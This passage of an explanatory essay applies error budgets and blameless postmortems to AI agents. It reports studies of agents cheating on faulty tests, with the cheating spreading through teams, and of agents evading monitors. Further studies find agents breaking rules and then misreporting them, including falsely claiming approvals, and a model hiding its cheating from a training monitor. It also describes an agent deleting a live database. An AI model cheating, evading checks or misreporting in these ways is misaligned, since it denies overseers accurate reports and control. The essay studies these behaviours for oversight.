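where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs are free of failures, so the estimate for that task is 60 percent.

The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same five runs and k = 2, it would be 100 percent. It suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the one that works, but a customer asking for a refund gets one attempt. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate to separate consistency from skill. The first imaginary agent would score 1 and the second 0.81. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) extends this idea to runs with injected faults.

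Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve measures of reliability separate from accuracy. The measures cover consistency, robustness to disturbances, safety, and predictability, meaning whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. For consistency, they score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

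The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks were the 26 sound airline tasks from *τ-bench* and 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires browsing the web and handling files. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable, with moderate reliability gains on *τ-bench* and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the request was reworded.

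Recent models have also become better at stating how confident they should be overall, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. An agent with that skill could hand its doubtful cases to a person and leave much of its error budget unused. Two tests, each run with one software setup, are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, but they show that a company cannot infer reliability from an accuracy score.

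### Thirty thousand clean runs

Some failures are so rare that a record without any of them proves little. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 runs.

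A web service with three million requests a month receives 30,000 in about seven hours, but an agent that handles 200 tasks a day needs 150 days to reach that number. By then its operators will probably have changed the model, the prompt or the tools, and strictly speaking they should start counting again, because the earlier runs are evidence about a different agent.

Real records are often too short to show that agents meet a strict target. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and some from the research group Transluce, which published the study. Zhang looked for behaviors including monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without permission. Severe cases appeared in 0.0 percent of the 3,671 Transluce sessions, which after rounding means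 none or one. The upper bound on the rate is 0.08 percent if there were none and 0.13 percent if there was one. This is a good record, but it could not support a target of 1 in 10,000 (0.01 percent), even if the judge missed no cases.

Ordinary monthly budgets have a milder form of this problem. At 200 tasks a day and a target of 99.9 percent, an agent is allowed six failures in 30 days. If failures are independent, an agent whose true failure rate is a third below the limit would exceed its budget about one month in nine, and an agent at twice the limit would stay within budget about one month in 22. Measuring over a quarter would reduce the effect of luck but delay the response to a bad agent.

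Operators can get more data on rare failures by counting the forbidden actions that agents attempt and safeguards block. Telukunta and colleagues would monitor these blocked attempts for each agent, along with other signals. Blocked attempts do no harm and should be more common than successful ones, much like the near misses that chemical plants study. Their count shows how often an agent tries something forbidden, but not how often a safeguard will fail to stop it.

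### Copies share their faults

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but a thousand copies of one model given the same unclear instruction may well misread it in the same way, rather than in different ways as a thousand clerks would.

Even a weak tendency to fail together makes a large difference. Suppose each of m runs has variance σ² and every pair of runs has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

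(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the second factor the design effect. For 1,000 runs with a correlation ρ of 0.01, it is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Those runs therefore give an estimate of the failure rate only as precise as one from 91 independent runs. Adding more runs of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here.

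A correlation of 0.01 between runs in a group is large when failures are rare. If one run in 10,000 fails, then after one failure, every other run in the group has about a 1 in 100 chance of failing too. The value is only an illustration, and operators would have to measure it for their own agents. They can also vary the conditions between groups of runs. With the same correlation within each group, thirty groups of 1,000 runs would be worth about 2,700 independent runs, provided that the groups had no faults in common. Telukunta and colleagues recommend using different base models for critical work, so that a single fault is less likely to affect all of it.

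Requests to a website also fail together when a server goes down, but this matters less for measuring the budget because monitoring software can check every request. With agents, people can usually check only a sample of the work and have to estimate the rest, and correlated failures make that estimate less reliable. Correlation also makes the budget run out in bursts. A shared fault may do nothing for months and then use up the whole budget in an afternoon, when an unusual input reaches every copy of the agent.

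### How cheating spread between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents and six commercial models, but 16,129 of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

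Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of everyone's submissions, where software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, 33 percent cheated even though the file was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions that told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions omitted it. In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

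Catching a cheat did not always prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers rejected 171 of 172 cheats, so copies of a model do not always share blind spots. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file went on to cheat, even though it was nearly always labeled as rejected.

In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters reached only 12 percent. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82 percent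 of warned agents cheated after the system accepted a cheat, compared with 20 percent when the cheat carried no label.

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. The setting was also unusually favorable to copying, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and no honest program could pass. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

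The consequences for an error budget are still serious, because the "accepted" label came from the kind of automatic check that would also supply the indicator. As cheating spread through a team, more code would pass the tests, so measured success would rise and more of the budget would seem to remain.

### Errors that nobody can undo

An error budget counts all failures equally, but agents' failures differ enormously in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most of them as harmless and a few as catastrophic, and recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result. An agent may delete something along the way and still reach the right result.

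Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving by severity of harm. The last column of the table below adds a kind of budget that would suit each level.

| Harm | Share of reports | Suitable budget |
|---|---|---|
| No real damage | 40.7% | Spendable, with occasional checks |
| Recoverable loss | 38.1% | Spendable |
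| Real cost to recover | 17.1% | Small, with a cap on each action |
| Irreversible or critical | 3.4% | Zero, enforced by permissions |

The site left the remaining 0.7 percent unrated. These shares do not show how often agents do each kind of harm, because they come from unverified user reports classified by a language model, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a clumsy sentence. They do suggest that a single budget would consist mostly of minor failures, which would make the few serious ones hard to see. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard limit.

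The budget for irreversible errors has to be zero, and counting errors cannot enforce that because it registers them only after they happen. Operators have to prevent the agent from taking the action on its own, either by withholding the credentials it needs or by requiring a person's approval each time. A written prohibition is much weaker. Rabanser and colleagues recount that an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

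Microsoft's package sets a target of 99.5 percent for task success, which leaves an error budget of 0.5 percent, and a target of 100 percent for policy compliance, which leaves none. A single policy violation can cause the package to withdraw a new version of an agent. This limits the damage to one violation, which is acceptable if the violation is a badly worded reply but not if it destroys the only copy of a customer's records.

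Permissions also cannot stop an agent from doing a permitted thing wrongly. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation that Rabanser and colleagues found in *τ-bench*, and an agent whose job is to issue refunds needs permission to do so. Capping each refund, or delaying the payment by a day, can limit the loss to what a spendable budget can cover. Some actions change category with the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists, so permission to delete it should depend on the backup.

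Cheating has a measured rate, which makes it possible to work out what a budget for it would involve. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which an AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on a task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results and the design, in which Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Suppose an organization gives its agents 10,000 tasks over 30 days and accepts cheating in 0.1 percent of them, or ten tasks:

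| Model | Cheating rate in tests | Cheats in 10,000 tasks | Burn rate | Budget lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 | 8 | 3.75 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 410 | 41 | 17.6 hours |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 800 | 80 | 9 hours |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5,090 | 509 | 1.4 hours |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the scenarios test whether an agent will cheat, and ordinary work may offer far fewer opportunities to do so. If the rates in ordinary work were a hundredth of those in the tests, GPT-6.2 Astra would use 8 percent of the monthly budget and Grok 4.7 would use five times the budget. The test rates are also uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent.

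The rate also varies across sets of real sessions. Zhang found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 percent of the public sessions, far above the rate in Transluce's sessions. An organization would therefore have to measure the rate for its own agents on its own work.

A single cheating rate also combines errors that do very different amounts of harm. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Whether an error budget should allow such a deletion depends on whether the other team can rebuild the file.

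### What a spent budget sets off

Developers are careful with their error budget because they want their launches to go ahead. An agent has no launch of its own, so it lacks this incentive, though the people who deploy it may have it. The agent will change its behavior only if software or an operator changes what it is allowed to do.

Telukunta and colleagues propose tying an agent's autonomy to its remaining error budget. While plenty of the budget is left, operators may let the agent do more without asking. As the budget shrinks, they send more of the agent's decisions to people for review, and once it is gone, they stop expanding the agent's powers. The rule is plausible, but none of the paper's three empirical studies tests it. They classify past failures, compare the available tools and rate how well companies govern their agents.

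More review also requires more reviewers. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 1,670 hours a month, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. Few organizations would keep ten reviewers on standby for months when the agent performs badly. A workable policy would give the agent less to do, or have people review only the tasks where an error would do serious harm.

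Halting new versions, the counterpart of Google's release freeze, makes sense if a new version caused the trouble. Agents can also get worse without any release, for example if another company changes a tool they depend on or a cheat enters their shared records. In the last case, Vaid's results suggest that restarting the agents may remove much of what they have picked up, a remedy with no equivalent in a human team. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated, close to the 32 percent among agents that had started with an empty file. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the shared file would also help.

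Much of this already exists as software. Microsoft's package can alert an operator when an agent uses its budget at twice the sustainable rate and page someone at ten times. When the budget runs out, it can cut the agent off. A new version first runs on copies of real tasks without affecting anything, then handles 5 percent of the real work, then 25 percent and finally all of it. The package returns to the old version if the new one uses its budget at more than five times the sustainable rate, if costs jump or if the agent violates any policy. Microsoft documents these functions in detail but gives no results from agents in live use.

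An error budget applies only after deployment. Rabanser and colleagues would also require an agent to reach minimum levels of consistency and safety before it leaves a trial environment, with stricter levels where no person checks its output. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to someone who reads all its output, but it should not work unsupervised.

### An agent that can see its budget

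Microsoft's package also includes tools that let an agent look up its own objective, how much of its error budget it has used, and the progress of its rollout. An agent could then ask for help sooner when its budget is nearly gone.

An agent could also improve its numbers without improving its work. It might decline hard tasks, split an easy task into ten to raise the total, or report a doubtful result as a success. It might also take more risks while plenty of budget remains. Error budgets encourage developers to do the same, but an agent's risks may include shortcuts that nobody has approved.

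The evidence for this worry is indirect but not weak. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about how the system accepted work led many lone agents to cheat, and a visible budget would give agents more information of the same kind. In Zhang's real sessions, some coding agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Reward Hacking in the Wild lists 87 reports of agents faking a metric and 45 of agents tampering with tests. Training agents to stay within budget could make matters worse. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which developers added a monitor to the reward a model received in training. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its written reasoning.

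Operators can make such gaming harder by keeping the count on a system the agent cannot change, deciding which tasks count before the agent sees them, and accepting work only after it passes tests the agent has never seen, as Vaid recommends. People can check a random sample of finished tasks and compare the failures they find with those the agent reported. If they find many more, the operators should distrust the whole count and cut the agent's autonomy, however much budget it appears to have left.

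## Blameless postmortems among people

An error budget shows how much of a service failed, but not why. To find out why, the team has to ask the people who were working on the service at the time, some of whom may have caused the failure. In a blameless postmortem, they explain, without fear of punishment, why each action made sense to them when they took it.

### How punishment could cause the next outage

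The best-known argument for the practice is John Allspaw's *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, written in 2012 for Etsy's engineering blog and later republished on his own blog, Kitchen Soap. Allspaw describes a cycle that begins when an engineer's action contributes to a failure and managers punish, shame or retrain the engineer. Engineers then trust their managers less and keep quiet about what they did and saw. Managers lose track of how people actually do the work, and engineers hear less about latent conditions, the weaknesses that do harm only when something else goes wrong. Unreported weaknesses don't get repaired, so another failure becomes more likely.

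Allspaw disputes the idea that punishment would break the cycle at the start by making people more careful. He cites the resilience engineering researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says people have accidents because they believe that what is about to happen is impossible, that it has nothing to do with what they are doing, or that the result they want is worth the risk. Fear of punishment cannot influence someone who sees no danger, but it could influence someone who knowingly takes a risk, so Allspaw's argument is weaker in that case.

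An engineer's silence about a mistake does a little less harm in software than in most workplaces, because logs record which command the engineer ran and when. But investigators still need the engineer to explain what they expected the command to do and why a warning looked like another false alarm, and a frightened engineer can withhold both.

### Just culture and the second story

The psychologist James Reason argued in the 1990s that an organization learns about its latent conditions largely from its own staff, who will report their mistakes only if they expect fair treatment. He said an organization that treats them fairly has a just culture, which still draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. *Reckoning with the harm we do* (DeVita, 2023) quotes a definition from aviation, under which organizations do not punish front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience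 and training, but do not tolerate gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts.

Sidney Dekker, who writes on human error, asked who gets to draw that line. Etsy relied on the engineers who do the work, because managers could not place the line correctly on their own. Allspaw was arguing against what Dekker called the "Bad Apple Theory", the view that an organization gets rid of human error by getting rid of the people who err.

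*Behind Human Error*, by Dekker and four colleagues, distinguishes two ways of describing the same accident. In a first story, investigators give human error as the cause, say what people should have done and tell them to be more careful. In a second story, they treat the error as an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organization and ask what made the action seem reasonable at the time.

First stories come easily because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was after learning of it. *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016) describes how this bias leads investigators to fill their findings with things that did not happen, such as a check that nobody made. They then name one of these as the cause, and their recommendation amounts to "Next time, do what you should."

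### From the trigger to the archive

Google decides in advance which incidents require a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers:

- an outage that users notice and that exceeds a set threshold
- any loss of data
- a release that the engineer on call had to undo, or traffic that the engineer had to reroute
- a repair that took too long
- a failure that the monitoring missed

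Anyone with a stake in the service can also ask for one.

At Etsy, the people closest to an incident draft a timeline from chat transcripts, logs and graphs. Before the group meets, a facilitator who had no part in the incident talks to the people others would usually blame and finds out what worries them. Everyone who appears in the timeline then attends an hour-long meeting and spends 35 to 40 minutes of it going through the timeline step by step.

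The facilitator asks how things happened rather than why, because "why" tends to produce defensive answers and evidence for a story the questioner already has in mind. If an engineer says something seemed a little off, the facilitator asks what the engineer was looking at. If someone calls a decision obvious, the facilitator asks whether it was obvious to everyone else in the room. Many of these questions come from the critical decision method, an interview technique the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s to bring out knowledge experts use without noticing.

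People start to suggest fixes within minutes of a postmortem meeting starting. The facilitator asks them to write the ideas down and wait, since the full timeline often makes the early ones pointless. A few people who know the systems think the list over for about two working days before they turn any of it into tasks. Each task needs an owner and a priority.

Etsy and Google disagree about the purpose of postmortems. Google mainly wants to prevent a recurrence, while Allspaw and colleagues at Etsy want people to learn how the work is normally done, and think a good meeting may produce no fixes. A hasty fix can complicate the system and cause new accidents, and another graph on a crowded dashboard makes the important ones harder to see. They consider a meeting successful if at least one person learned something that will affect their work and at least half of those present would come to another.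 A meeting could meet that standard and leave the fault in place. Google's aim guards against this, but it also encourages people to stop asking questions once they have found something to fix.

At Google, senior engineers review the draft postmortem to check whether it preserves the important data, covers the incident's full impact, examines the causes in enough depth and prioritizes the fixes correctly. The team then circulates it widely and adds it to an archive. Reading groups discuss old postmortems, and new engineers act out the incidents they describe as training.

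Google also rewards people in public. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he rolled it back. He received two small bonuses and applause from an audience of thousands, though a short outage that is quickly fixed is easier to applaud than one that lasts all night.

### The deleted database

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost much of its main database on January 31, 2017. According to its first notice (GitLab, 2017), an engineer deleted a database directory late in the evening, realized after a second or two that he was on the wrong server, and stopped the deletion, but only 4.5 of about 300 gigabytes were left. GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours, and the company permanently lost more than six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

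This is a first story, and some outsiders read it that way. *Problems With Database Problems*, a SQLServerCentral editorial for database specialists, singled out "competence and care" and asked whether GitLab's staff were skilled enough.

The second story is in GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). The database was under heavy load that evening, partly from spam and partly from a background job that was deleting an employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse. The load stopped the copying of data to a standby server. To restart it, engineers had to empty the standby's data directory by hand and run a copying program, which hung without explanation. The program does this whenever it is waiting for the main server, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual made that clear, and the colleague who knew was not there. After several attempts,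 an engineer suspected that leftover files were in the way and set out to empty the standby's directory again, but he was working on the main server.

Working backups would have made this a much smaller accident. But the nightly backup had been failing because it used an older version of the database software than the server did. The system emailed failure notices, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers, assuming the other backups were enough.

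GitLab recovered from a copy about six hours old, which existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a test that afternoon. According to the first notice, the same engineer later deleted the directory. Without his copy, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. Dismissing him would not have fixed the broken backups.

GitLab analyzed the incident with the "five whys", a technique in which people ask why about each successive answer. One chain of questions starts with the outage and ends with the troll's abuse report. A second, much more useful chain starts with the slow recovery and ends, after eight questions, with the finding that nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

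Neither chain covers why the engineer could mistake one server for the other, but one of GitLab's 15 follow-up items addresses this by making the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer is using. Another is to appoint an owner for data durability. GitLab chose to focus on making recovery quick and practicing it rather than on blocking dangerous commands, which would prevent only one of the many ways to lose data.

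The engineer had written his name in the working notes, which GitLab made public during the recovery. He did not mind, but the company decided to remove names in future. By 2022, the template in GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* stated that a root cause can "never be a person" and suggested using job titles instead of names.

### Postmortems in bulk

A company that keeps hundreds of postmortems can also look for patterns that no single team would see. *How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022; figures set out in Satarin's 2023 slides of the same title) covers 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting service. About 40 percent of the incidents began with a bug in code or configuration, but engineers ended nearly 80 percent of all incidents without a code or configuration fix. Most often they rolled back a release or changed the infrastructure,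 for example by adding capacity.

In about 30 percent of the incidents, poor documentation and procedures or manual steps slowed the repair even after the engineers knew the cause. In 17 percent, the service lacked monitoring that might have caught the problem. More monitoring would not always have been the best remedy, because 70 percent of the incidents with no monitor came from code bugs, which are hard to monitor for. The study therefore recommends better testing before release. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) has since applied the same questions to services that run AI models.

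Such studies depend on what people wrote down. Ghosh and colleagues left out about 35 percent of incidents because the postmortems were incomplete, and those incidents may have differed from the rest. Among the 152 incidents they kept, they classed the lesson learned as unclear in 37.5 percent.

The most common defect in postmortems may be naming only one cause. In *AutoARTS*, Dogga, Bansal and colleagues analyzed 2,051 serious incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. More than three quarters had more than one contributing factor, and the average was 3.6. In one incident, a customer sent 60 times the load that a service could handle, and the postmortem gave load as the cause. But neither the customer nor the service had limited the number of requests, failed requests did not release the resources they had taken, and no alarm covered the early symptoms. The team also could not see its measurements,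 because it kept them on the service that was down. Fixing one or two of these weaknesses might have prevented the outage.

Microsoft's engineers had to choose one label from a long list for each incident. Dogga and colleagues checked 1,241 postmortems and found that 29 percent of the labels were wrong. In a much larger sample, about 20 percent of incidents were labeled "Other".

### Looking for gaps in control

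One alternative, Nancy Leveson's STAMP framework, does away with the chain of causes. Nolan (2020) presents it to site reliability engineers in *Constraints and Controls*, and Google now uses it for losses that it cannot tolerate even once.

Leveson gives the example of a training exercise in which a fighter pilot selected a dummy missile and fired a live one at another aircraft. An antenna was blocking the dummy's tube, so the plane's software substituted another missile, as designed. Nolan compares this with an outage at Reddit in August 2016. Before maintenance, engineers turned off the program that adds and removes servers so that it would not act on bad data. A second program, which manages the settings of Reddit's systems, turned it back on, and the site went down. Neither system had a broken part, so a search for one would have found nothing.

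Leveson starts from the hazards and works out constraints, the conditions that must hold for the system to be safe. Designers then need controls that enforce each constraint and feedback that shows whether it still holds. After an incident, investigators look for controls that failed or were missing. People and team practices can be controls too. Nolan counts the weekly meeting where a team reviews its outages, the error budget it shares with developers, and the managers who watch whether engineers are getting too many alerts.

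At GitLab, one constraint would have been that a recent copy of the database must always be available. The nightly backup was the control and the failure emails were the feedback, and neither worked. An analyst could have found that gap months earlier, without an accident to investigate. The method takes more preparation than a timeline because someone who knows the system well must first work out the constraints. Nolan argues from examples and has no data on whether the method leads to better repairs than a good ordinary postmortem.

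### Do people report more, and does it help?

The best evidence that fear keeps people silent comes from hospitals. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, who compared eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Staff rated their managers and colleagues in a survey. Another researcher, who had not seen the error data or survey results, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

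Edmondson expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their correlation with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74. Either the staff of good managers made more errors or they admitted more of them, and the second explanation fits better with how the errors were discovered. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody reported them, but 0.31, which was not statistically significant, for those that investigators also found in the charts. The blind ranking of openness also closely matched the error rates. A nurse in one of the punitive units recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine.

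The study covered only eight units, so the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected. Still, the study supports Allspaw's argument that punishment leads people to stay silent. It also means that a company that stops punishing people should expect to hear about more mistakes at first, and that a unit may report few errors because its staff are afraid to report them.

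Aviation relies on the same idea. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Such programs, including Britain's CHIRP, show that people will report their own mistakes when they are protected from punishment. Researchers cannot tell from these programs how much the reports reduced accidents, because reporting is voluntary and flying became safer for many other reasons in the same period.

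The evidence that openness prevents harm is much weaker. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) found nine quantitative studies that compared how safe hospital staff felt to speak up with objective measures such as errors and infections, but drew no clear conclusion from them. Five reported a significant relationship, but its direction was inconsistent. In two of them, teams that felt safer reported fewer errors, the opposite of Edmondson's result. In a radiation oncology department, physicians felt safer than the other professions but were less likely to use the reporting system.

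A survey of nurses, *The relationship between patient safety culture and patient safety competency*, found that each extra point on the score for comfort in speaking up was associated with 48 percent lower odds of medication errors. The survey measured both at the same time, so it cannot show that one caused the other.

There seems to be no controlled evidence that blamelessness reduces software outages. In the *Postmortem Culture* chapter of its first SRE book, Google says that its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages. In the chapter of the same name in its second, it says that a truly blameless culture makes systems more reliable. Both claims rest on experience, without figures or comparisons. Kripa Krishnan recalls in *Communications of the ACM* that Google departments that had looked for someone to blame after past outages were more reluctant to join the company's disaster exercises,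 but she does not link this reluctance to the number of outages.

A software company could test blameless postmortems better than a hospital can, because monitoring counts failed requests whether or not anyone reports them, which removes much of Edmondson's problem. A large company could introduce the postmortems in randomly chosen teams first, then compare the share of requests that fail in those teams and the others. Average repair time would be a poor measure because a few very long outages dominate it. The trial would need many teams and several years because severe outages are rare, and engineers who move between teams would make the comparison less clear.

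### Blame under another name

Many engineers doubt that their companies are blameless in practice. Most of the technology workers DeVita interviewed and surveyed described harm or trauma from incidents. One engineer's chief technology officer threatened to fire them unless they took the blame. Another had seen "some very blameful conclusions come out of blameless postmortems". Others blamed themselves, even when things had gone as well as they could have. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part, so these accounts do not show how common the problem is.

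Some practitioners conclude that a blameless postmortem is impossible. In a conference talk by Hoffman, Lauter and Gallego (2016), all of Etsy, Gallego argued for "blame awareness" instead. People will blame, so the facilitator should point it out without shaming anyone. This ought to make the account more truthful. An engineer who is not allowed to criticize a colleague will probably still think the criticism, and it will affect what the engineer writes. If the engineer says aloud that the colleague should have checked, the facilitator can ask why a check seemed unnecessary.

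Others worry that nobody will be accountable. Allspaw replies that the engineer who made a mistake knows most about it, and therefore has to help design the fixes and teach everyone else. Dekker similarly suggests holding people accountable by asking them for their account of what happened. That works for honest mistakes. A just culture still allows punishment for sabotage or gross negligence, but someone has to decide which cases qualify, usually a manager who already knows how badly things turned out. The safety researcher Richard Cook, whom DeVita quotes, called just culture "almost entirely a fig leaf for the usual management blame assignment".

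Scott Sagan reached a similar view from his study of the American nuclear defense system, arguing that politics distorts what organizations learn from accidents. The causes are usually open to several interpretations, leaders favor the ones that protect them, people who expect blame leave things out of their reports, and secrecy keeps other units from learning what happened. A blameless postmortem addresses junior staff's fear of blame but not the interests of senior staff, which it may even protect. For example, GitLab's recovery took so long partly because the company had put its test systems on slow, cheap disks, and a report that names nobody presents this as a fact about the equipment rather than somebody's decision. Neutral facilitators and readers from other teams can correct some of this, though senior managers still decide which repairs to pay for.

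Many of those repairs never happen, or come too late. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023), which examines a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service, reports that incidents with the same or a similar cause often recur soon, in some cases because the first response left the cause unresolved. Nolan wants managers to track whether teams complete their most important postmortem tasks, but she warns against turning this into a quota, because a team that has just found a serious new risk should be free to deal with it first, even if its overdue tasks increase.

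## Postmortems when an AI agent made the mistake

A blameless postmortem protects people who could lose a job or a reputation by telling the truth. An AI agent has neither to lose, so a promise not to punish it gives it no new reason to be honest. Yet agents often leave their own violations out of their reports. Operators therefore need to know why agents omit them, and what evidence they can use besides the agents' reports.

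### What takes the place of fear

In the cycle Allspaw described, engineers kept quiet about mistakes because they feared managers would punish them. With an agent, the pressure to hide mistakes can come earlier, in training. Developers reward a model for answers that a grader, often another model, scores highly. If reports that admit failure score worse than reports that claim success, the model learns to claim success, and an operator's promises after an incident won't undo that. Job instructions can add to the pressure, for example when they require the agent to keep going until the work is done.

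*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacked an approval. The honest course was to stop and report back. When the rule was written in an internal document, twelve open-weight models broke it in 32.2 percent of runs. The rate was 43.6 percent when the software also urged them to finish the task. The agent had nearly always seen the rule before it used any of the work tools, so ignorance explains very few of these violations.

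Another model then judged the agents' final reports on a sample of 178 violations. Sixty reports falsely claimed that the agent had followed the rule, and 49 described the action without calling it a violation. Only 67 disclosed the violation, most of them with a justification. One agent falsely recorded that a finance chief had given approval, submitted a regulatory return on that basis, and reported the approval as fact. The sample contains only tasks on which the agent had kept the rule until the software prompted it to proceed, so the shares may differ for other violations.

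*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compared agents' reports with the reasoning they wrote while working. As in Vaid's experiments, each programming task had a test that contradicted the specification, so a program that followed the specification could not pass. Five of the seven models cheated, in a total of 467 runs. The reasoning identified the conflict in 97 percent of those runs, but the report explained it clearly in only 30 percent. In 35 percent, the reasoning considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice, which is about as close as this kind of evidence comes to showing fear of getting caught.

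The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 runs. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 runs, but in 70 of those it clearly explained what it had done. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 runs and never gave a clear explanation. Operators therefore cannot rely on a general finding about whether agents admit cheating, and have to test the model they use.

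Ozer and Nti also tried something close to a promise of blamelessness. They told the agents to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and added that reporting it was an acceptable outcome. The agents then cheated in none of the 280 runs, which covered all seven models. The new wording both gave permission to fail and settled which instruction took priority, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Including both takes an operator almost no effort.

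### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgment calls. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer. This is meant to remove the pressure to hide mistakes. NASA's reporting program for pilots relies on a similar separation, because NASA collects the reports but has no power to punish pilots.

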